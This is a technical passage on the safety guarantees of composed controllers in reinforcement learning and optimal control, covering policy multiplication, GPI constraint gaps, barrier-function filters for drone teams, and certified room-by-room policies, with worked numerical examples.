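A composed controller inherits any ban on transitions in the passive dynamics. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) gives physically forbidden transitions a passive probability of zero. Every LMDP controller multiplies the passive probabilities, so a zero stays zero even if the learned desirabilities are badly wrong. The ban is only as reliable as the model, however, because a real robot could still slip through a doorway even if the model gives that transition zero probability.

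The composite controller also inherits any ban in the shared running cost. If crossing a wet floor has infinite cost, the floor's desirability is zero in every component and therefore in the composite. A finite penalty only makes crossings less likely, but the composite still crosses no more often than the component that crosses most often.

One can also treat a hazard as an exit from a safe region. *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods* (2022) adds η times the probability of leaving the region to the expected cost. Because a run ends when it leaves the region, this term becomes a final cost of η on the region's edge. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* formulates the underlying problem as minimizing cost while keeping the exit probability below a limit. *Higher-Order Approximation of Exit Functionals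 in Sampling-Based Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2026) estimates the exit probability from the trajectories it already simulates to compute the control, and uses that estimate to adjust η.

If every component meets the limit from a given start state, the composite does too, even though composition can lower the penalty for failing. For example, with ten components, each with weight 1 and η = 10, the soft minimum gives a final cost of 10 − log 10 = 7.7 at the edge. If even one component omits the penalty, the final cost there falls to about zero or below, and failing becomes as acceptable as reaching a target.

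The Boolean task algebra needs similar care because its tasks specify which goals are acceptable but not what to avoid on the way. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) adds a series of penalties, each larger than the last by a factor at least as large as the number of steps in the longest detour the agent might need. If an ordinary step has a penalty of 0.1 and the factor is 20, each step in an unwanted region has a penalty of 2 and each step in a forbidden region has a penalty of 40. The agent then prefers any available detour to crossing either region.

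The algebra's formulas for OR, AND and NOT preserve this behaviour if all unwanted regions count equally, transitions are deterministic and the components are optimal. With strictly forbidden regions, however, the agent has to learn each "avoid this region" task separately, and combining two of them can fail because the best route that avoids both regions may not be the best route for either task alone. Leahy and colleagues found that the agent may then loop forever.

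### Multiplying policies can create a collision

Averaging Q-functions, the approximate rule for AND, multiplies policies instead of mixing them. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle by choosing a sideways movement *a*, and collides if *a* is between −0.5 and 0.5. Policy 1 passes on the left, drawing *a* from a normal distribution with mean −1, and policy 2 passes on the right, drawing *a* from one with mean 1. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.3.

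| Controller | Distribution of a | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | Normal, mean −1 | 4.8% |
| Policy 2 | Normal, mean 1 | 4.8% |
| Equal mixture | Two peaks, at −1 and 1 | 4.8% |
| Geometric mean | Normal, mean 0 | 90% |

After rescaling, the geometric mean √(π₁π₂) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation of 0.3. It favours movements to which neither policy assigns a very low probability compared with the alternatives, and these lie in the middle, where the obstacle is. Drawing one movement from each policy and averaging the two would be even worse, with a collision probability of 98%.

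The amount of overlap between the policies limits how bad the geometric mean can be. Let S be the sum (or integral) of √(π₁π₂) over all actions, the same number that measures disagreement in Haarnoja and colleagues' bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a set of dangerous actions E satisfies

P(E) ≤ √(P₁(E) P₂(E)) / S

If the policies are identical, the bound equals their shared probability. In the obstacle example, S is only 0.004, so the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. An engineer could calculate S before running the robot and treat a small value as a warning.

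By the same inequality, multiplication has the advantage that if either policy gives the dangerous actions zero probability, so does the geometric mean. Under OR, those actions have zero probability only if every component with a positive weight gives them zero probability. But a Boltzmann policy with finite Q-values gives some probability to every action that its reference policy allows, so a learned penalty for collisions does not rule them out completely.

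### GPI protects only the reward

The GPI theorem guarantees that the new policy earns at least as much reward as every stored policy. A constraint outside the reward has no effect on the calculation.

Suppose engineers ban a robot from a loading bay during training, so every stored policy takes a ten-step route around the bay to a shelf, although a four-step route goes through it. Each step has a reward of −1, and the reward doesn't include the ban. Stepping into the bay and then following a stored policy to the shelf has a value of −4, compared with −10 for going around, so the GPI policy enters the bay. No stored policy did this, but the new policy earns more reward, as the theorem requires. The theorem for the entropy-regularized version from Hunt and colleagues also covers only the reward and the entropy bonus, so it doesn't rule out entering the bay.

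Feng and colleagues point out this gap and address it by using successor features to predict constraint costs as well as rewards. Their policy chooses the action that maximizes predicted reward minus λ times the predicted constraint cost, where λ sets the penalty for a violation. In the loading-bay example, the penalty for entering must be more than 6 to make the shortcut unattractive, so a penalty of 1 would be too small.

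They estimate λ from the stored policies' predicted rewards and costs, and update it as the agent moves. In three simulated environments, their method generally had the fewest failures of the methods compared. In the four-room environment, updating λ also led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Their theorem limits how far the policy's total of reward and λ-weighted constraint term can fall below the optimum. It does not guarantee that the policy meets the constraint, because extra reward can offset a violation in that total.

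### Learned desirabilities

The path identity assumes that every z_k satisfies the linear Bellman equation exactly. A learned function might satisfy it only up to a factor between exp(−ε) and exp(ε) in each interior state. Repeating the derivation with these errors shows that, for hazards on trajectories of at most T steps,

P(E) ≤ exp(2εT) Σ m_k(x₀) P_k(E)

Here P_k is the path distribution of the controller built from the learned z_k, so tests of that controller can still estimate P_k(E). With ε = 0.01, the factor is 1.22 for ten steps but 7.4 for a hundred. The guarantee is therefore useful for short tasks or very accurate solutions. In a long task, errors could shift the weights towards those in Heck and colleagues' example. If each policy had a weight of 0.9 at the junction where it takes the fatal action, the composite would fail with probability 0.9.

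*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) studies imperfect components that take turns within a run. Each is trained with a penalty of K per safety violation. If a component falls short of the best possible total by δ, it causes at most δ/K violations on average, even if violations account for the whole shortfall. A run that uses up to m components therefore has at most mδ/K violations on average. With δ = 0.5, K = 10 and four components, the limit is 0.2. This limit grows with every switch, unlike the average in the path identity.

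### Wrong dynamics

The identity can fail when the model is wrong, even if z is exact for that model. In the earlier example, a point has to finish very close to either −1 or +1. At 0, the composite applies no force and relies on noise to move the point. If the real system has no noise, a point that starts at 0 stays there. Either component alone would have moved it to a target, so the point would always hit a hazard placed at 0 in the final moment under the composite, but never under either component.

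Choosing one component at random at the start, according to the weights, and using it throughout avoids this problem. The probability of a hazard in the real system is then the weighted average of the components' hazard probabilities in that system. This holds for any dynamics, even if the weights are inaccurate. Engineers still have to measure the components' probabilities in the real system, not in the model.

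This safeguard uses more control effort than the composite. Starting from cell 1 of the corridor, its average KL cost is 0.54, compared with 0.10 for the composite. *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems* instead filters the composite's actions through separate safety constraints.

### Negative weights

With negative weights, the path identity still holds algebraically, but the result is no longer an average. The earlier subtraction example recovered controller B from the two-exit controller and controller A, with weights of 6.25 and −5.25 in cell 1. The two-exit controller visits cell 2 with probability 0.32 and A with probability 0.19 (exactly 4/21), so the formula gives 6.25 × 0.32 − 5.25 × 4/21 = 1. This is correct, since B always visits cell 2, but it is far above both components' probabilities. Subtracting components can therefore turn two controllers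 that usually avoid a hazard into one that always enters it. The limit on KL cost also fails, since the components have KL costs of 0.10 and 0.36 and the result has a KL cost of 1.48.

### Components tested only from some start states

The safety bound compares controllers that start in the same state. If engineers have tested A only from the left half of a building and B only from the right half, their tests don't cover a composite that starts on the left, because it behaves like B part of the time and B wasn't tested there. The mixture weight limits the risk from the untested component. In cell 1, B has a weight of 0.16, so even if B always entered a hazard from there, it would add at most 0.16 to the composite's probability of entering one.

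When risk is averaged over start states, the composite can be riskier than either component. Suppose that leaving the corridor in a single step is dangerous, and that runs start in cell 1 or cell 3 with equal probability. Controller A leaves in one step with probability 0.81 from cell 1 and never from cell 3, an average of 0.40. Controller B has the same average by symmetry. The composite leaves in one step with probability 0.68 from either cell, so its average is also 0.68. This is higher because the composite gives each component the most weight in the cell where that component is most likely to leave in one step. The composite's average can never exceed the sum of the component averages, here 0.81, because no weight is larger than 1.

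*SPoRt* (2025) shows that if N independent test runs contain no violation, the probability that a run violates the property is at most ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For example, 300 runs without a violation give 95% confidence that this probability is at most 1%. The bound applies only to runs whose start states come from the same distribution as those in the test.

If two components each have such a 1% limit, the sum rule gives the composite a limit of 2%, with at least 90% confidence that both tests were right. A limit of 1% would require testing the components from each start state separately or testing the composite itself. When components run one after another, each new component starts wherever the last one stopped. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) therefore verifies each component between a starting region and a target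 region, and uses one component's target region as the next one's starting region.

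## Systems that compose certified controllers

The path identity requires accurate desirability functions and an accurate model of the dynamics. Engineers who lack these can add a filter that checks each of the composite controller's actions, or verify the component controllers separately and plan how to join them.

### A safety filter for teams of drones

In *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Lin Song and colleagues applied LMDP composition to simulated drones. The number of joint states grows exponentially with team size, so each drone solves the problem only for itself and the drones it communicates with, then carries out its own part. With 25 possible positions per drone, a team of ten has about 10¹⁴ joint states, but a drone that communicates with two others considers only 15,625.

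In one simulation, three drones flew over a 5-by-5 grid with random wind as the passive dynamics. The composite controller took them to new targets after some back-and-forth moves. Entering an obstacle had a high cost but was still possible.

The follow-up, *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, adds control barrier functions. A control barrier function h(x) is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. The filter accepts only controls that satisfy

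expected rate of change of h ≥ −h(x)

A drone may approach an obstacle quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as h nears zero. For a round obstacle,

h = (distance to centre)² − (radius + safety margin)²

The drone's controls are acceleration and turning, which don't change its position immediately, so they don't directly affect the rate of change of h. The method therefore applies the condition to a second function, h plus its rate of change, which also depends on the drone's speed and direction. If the preferred control violates the condition, the filter uses the closest control that satisfies it instead.

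In any given state, the condition has the form a·u ≥ b, which is linear in the control u. If every component's control u_k satisfies it, then so does their weighted average:

a · Σ m_k u_k = Σ m_k (a · u_k) ≥ b

This holds for non-negative weights that sum to 1, provided every component satisfies the condition at the composite's current state. In the simulations, the composite did not recompute the component controls for the new states it reached, so their earlier checks might not apply there. A second filter after mixing covers this case.

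### What the filter does to optimality

Song and colleagues describe the resulting control as safe and optimal. However, the composition theorem applies to controls calculated from desirability functions, and a filtered control no longer has that form. Suppose the condition is u ≥ −0.5 and two components with equal mixture weights have unfiltered controls of −2 and 1. Mixing them gives −0.5, which already satisfies the condition. Filtering them before mixing changes −2 to −0.5, so the mixture becomes 0.25.

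Mixing the unfiltered controls and filtering once would avoid this problem, but the result is generally not optimal if the filter ever changes the control, because each correction is based only on the current moment. A controller that accounted for the barrier from the start might turn earlier and use less effort.

The safety guarantee also has a gap. Song and colleagues rely on a lemma that the condition keeps the system safe with probability 1 even with noise, but a simple example contradicts it. Suppose a point must stay above 0, so h = x, and moves according to dx = u dt + σ dω. The control u = −x always satisfies the condition. Without noise, the point approaches 0 but never reaches it, whereas with noise it is certain to cross 0 eventually and in the long run spends half its time below 0. The condition guarantees only that the expected value of h shrinks no faster than e^(−t).

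In simulation, the filter nevertheless kept every drone in a team of three outside the required safety margin in all ten flights. In ten flights without the filter, one drone sometimes hit an obstacle. Ten flights without a collision show only that the collision rate is below 26%, with 95% confidence.

Song and colleagues then combined controllers for targets at (35, 28) and (35, 14) to reach a new target at (35, 21). The drone avoided the obstacles but missed the target by a distance they considered acceptable, as did a team of five drones in a similar test. They attribute the error to noise, the difficulty of combining time-dependent functions, and the composite controller's lack of feedback.

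The task itself is another likely cause. Composition is an OR, so it accepts either original target. The final costs used here grow linearly with distance from the target, so the composite cost is never lowest between the two targets. The theorem also requires the component tasks to share the same running cost, but here the running cost included the distance to each task's own target.

The filter requires a model of the drones' dynamics and noise, and the position of every obstacle. The barriers cover fixed obstacles but not collisions between drones. Each drone filters only its own control, so the team's extra computation grows linearly with the number of drones.

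### Barrier conditions that conflict

Every additional obstacle adds a condition, and there may be no control that satisfies all of them. Suppose that a robot in a corridor has a wall b metres ahead and a trolley a metres behind, approaching at 1 metre per second. The robot moves forward at speed u. With a and b as the two barrier functions, the conditions are

trolley: u − 1 ≥ −a, so u ≥ 1 − a
wall: −u ≥ −b, so u ≤ b

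The robot can always satisfy either condition alone. If a and b are both 1, any speed from 0 to 1 satisfies both. If they are both 0.4, the robot has to move at 0.6 or faster to satisfy one condition and at 0.4 or slower to satisfy the other. The conditions are compatible only if a + b is at least 1, and this sum shrinks by 1 metre every second whatever the robot does.

Composition can't resolve the conflict between the trolley and wall conditions. If one controller is designed only for the trolley and outputs 0.6, and another is designed only for the wall and outputs 0.4, their average of 0.5 violates both conditions. The linearity argument works only if each component satisfies every condition.

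One remedy is to let the filter violate conditions at a penalty. With equal quadratic penalties that outweigh its other objectives, the filter outputs 0.5 and violates each condition by 0.1. A higher penalty for one condition gives that condition priority. This method always produces an action and requires little computation, but the original guarantee no longer covers any condition that the filter violates.

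Engineers can also loosen the conditions by replacing −h with −kh for some k above 1. The conflict then begins only when a + b falls below 1/k, or 0.5 metres for k = 2. However, the robot can approach obstacles faster, so it relies more on strong brakes and an accurate model.

Merging the barrier functions with a soft minimum leaves a single condition to check but gives the robot no new options. When a and b are both 0.4, moving forward increases one distance as fast as it reduces the other. The merged function therefore falls at a rate of 0.5 whatever the robot's speed, while the condition allows at most 0.4.

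A more reliable remedy is to calculate in advance the set of states from which the robot can satisfy every condition indefinitely, and use the edge of that set as the barrier. In the corridor, this set is empty unless the robot can escape, for example through a side door. If it can, the new barrier makes it leave in time. The calculation requires a model of the robot and the trolley, and on a grid it quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. With 100 values per variable, one drone with four state variables has 100 million states, and five drones together have 10⁴⁰.

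### Learned policies with abstract models

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) assumes that engineers have a map of a building and a simulator for each room, and does not require equations for the dynamics. For each door in each room, an agent learns a policy for leaving by that door without running into moving adversaries.

A neural-network policy acting on raw observations is hard to analyse, so training also produces an abstract model. One network assigns each observation to one of a finite number of abstract states, and the model predicts the transitions between them. The policy's only input is the abstract state, so software can calculate its value in the model. A success after i steps counts as γ^i, so with γ = 0.99, leaving safely after 50 steps counts as 0.61.

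A planner then chooses a door in each room. It has to track which door the agent entered through, because a policy that is safe from one door may lead to a collision from another. The planning problem has one state for each way of passing from one room to another, plus a failure state. The planner uses each policy's value as the probability of reaching the next room. Multiplying these values along a route gives the correct discount, since γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶. As in the exit-state decomposition of LMDPs, the size of the planning problem depends on the doors, not on the number of states inside the rooms.

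The certificate concerns the accuracy of the abstract model. Let L be the average difference between the predicted and actual distributions of the next abstract state, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Averaged over the states that the policy visits, the error in its value is at most

γL/(1 − γ)

To estimate L, Delgrange and colleagues run the policy in the simulator, record the probability the model assigned to each abstract state that actually followed, and subtract the average from 1. With about 15,000 moves, adding 0.01 to this estimate gives an upper limit on L with 95% confidence. The estimate can be much too high when outcomes are random. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin has an L of 0 but an estimate of 0.5.

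The estimates ranged from 0.32 to 0.78. At γ = 0.99, they give upper bounds of 32 to 77 on the average error, although values can never exceed 1. A bound of 0.1 would require an estimate of about 0.001. The theorem is valid, but its bounds were too loose to certify useful success rates in these experiments.

### How the agent enters each room

The average in L depends on where the agent starts in training. Suppose it enters through the north door in 90% of training runs, where the model's error is 0.01, and through the south door in the other 10%, where the error is 0.5. If all runs have the same length, L is 0.059. But if the planner always sends the agent through the south door, the relevant error is 0.5.

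Delgrange and colleagues prove that the rooms' guarantees extend to the whole building if the agent's training in each room covers every state it will keep encountering there in use. The planner also needs a model of what the agent will find when it enters each room, and any error in that model weakens the guarantee. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, learned this entry model from runs in which the agent chose doors at random.

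The bound for the building multiplies the rooms' errors by a constant. When the agent can enter a room in the same states in training and in use, Delgrange and colleagues calculate this constant by taking the largest ratio between a state's entry probabilities in the two settings and raising it to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and only 100 states, the constant is about 14,000. Verifying policies from whole starting regions, as described earlier, would avoid relying on averages, but it requires a model of the transitions.

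### Predicted and observed success

The experiments used a grid world with rooms of 20 by 20 cells and a map for the video game Doom. In Doom, the agent receives a single frame along with its speed, direction and health. In both environments, the agent learned only four policies, one for each direction, and reused them in every room. It learned the grid policies with nine rooms and then used them in larger buildings. A standard deep Q-network performed poorly even with nine rooms, although it received extra rewards for moving closer to the goal.

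| Environment | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 adversaries | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
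| Doom, 14 adversaries | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 adversaries | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions for Doom were close, with a largest error of about 26%. In the grid world, they were too high by a factor of between 1.8 and 760. With nine rooms and three lives, the predicted value is equivalent to certain success after 83 steps, and the observed value to a 70% chance of success after about 420 steps. So the policies could be useful even when their predicted values were badly wrong.

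### Keeping the trade-offs between exits

The planner in this system uses one number for each policy, the value of leaving by the intended door. It counts leaving by any other door as a failure, even if the agent could still reach the goal from there. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) accounts for every exit. Its method is a form of model checking, which uses a complete model of a system to calculate properties such as the highest probability of reaching a goal under any policy.

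In their example, one policy leaves a component by exit 1 with probability 0.2 and by exit 2 with probability 0.7. For a second policy, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose the rest of the system succeeds with probability 0.8 from exit 1 and 0.3 from exit 2. The first policy gives an overall success probability of 0.37, and the second gives 0.54. If the rest of the system instead succeeds with probability 0.2 from exit 1 and 0.7 from exit 2, the overall probabilities are 0.53 for the first policy and 0.26 for the second.

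Keeping a single verified policy can therefore be insufficient, even if that policy looks best on its own. The first policy leaves the component successfully 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the second, but it does much worse in the first system. Keeping the best policy for each exit may not be enough either. A third policy that reaches the two exits with probabilities 0.45 and 0.5 is not the best for either exit. But if each exit leads to success half the time, the third policy succeeds with probability 0.475, compared with 0.45 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

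An LMDP needs only one solution per exit because its solutions can be added together. In an ordinary MDP, fully summarizing a component requires its Pareto curve, the set of combinations of exit probabilities where no policy can raise one probability without lowering another. An earlier method approximates the whole curve for every component, which in practice works only for components with at most three exits.

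Watanabe and colleagues calculate only the parts of the curve they need. They estimate the chance of success from each exit, find the best policy for each component given those estimates, and use the results to update the estimates for neighbouring components. They repeat this until the error is small enough.

They also reuse earlier results for similar estimates. Suppose the second policy is optimal when the exits are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and the first when they are worth 0.2 and 0.7. If a later copy of the component has exits worth 0.75 and 0.3, the second policy achieves 0.51. The earlier results also imply that no policy can achieve more than about 0.52. If the gap between these two values is small enough, the algorithm uses the stored result instead of solving the component again.

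If the algorithm stops, its answer is within a chosen error of the model's true optimum, but Watanabe and colleagues have not proved that it always stops. Most of their calculations used floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce errors, so they compared the answers with exact ones where possible. The method requires a complete model that is already divided into components.

In tests limited to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory, one version solved a model with about 660 million states in 273 seconds. The standard approach and the earlier compositional method both ran out of memory on it. But on a model with 850,000 states, the standard approach took 15 seconds and the fastest new version took 32. Maintaining the stored curves often took more time than it saved, and reusing results only for identical estimates was often faster. The curves were most useful when a component was slow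 to solve and the algorithm could often reuse its results.
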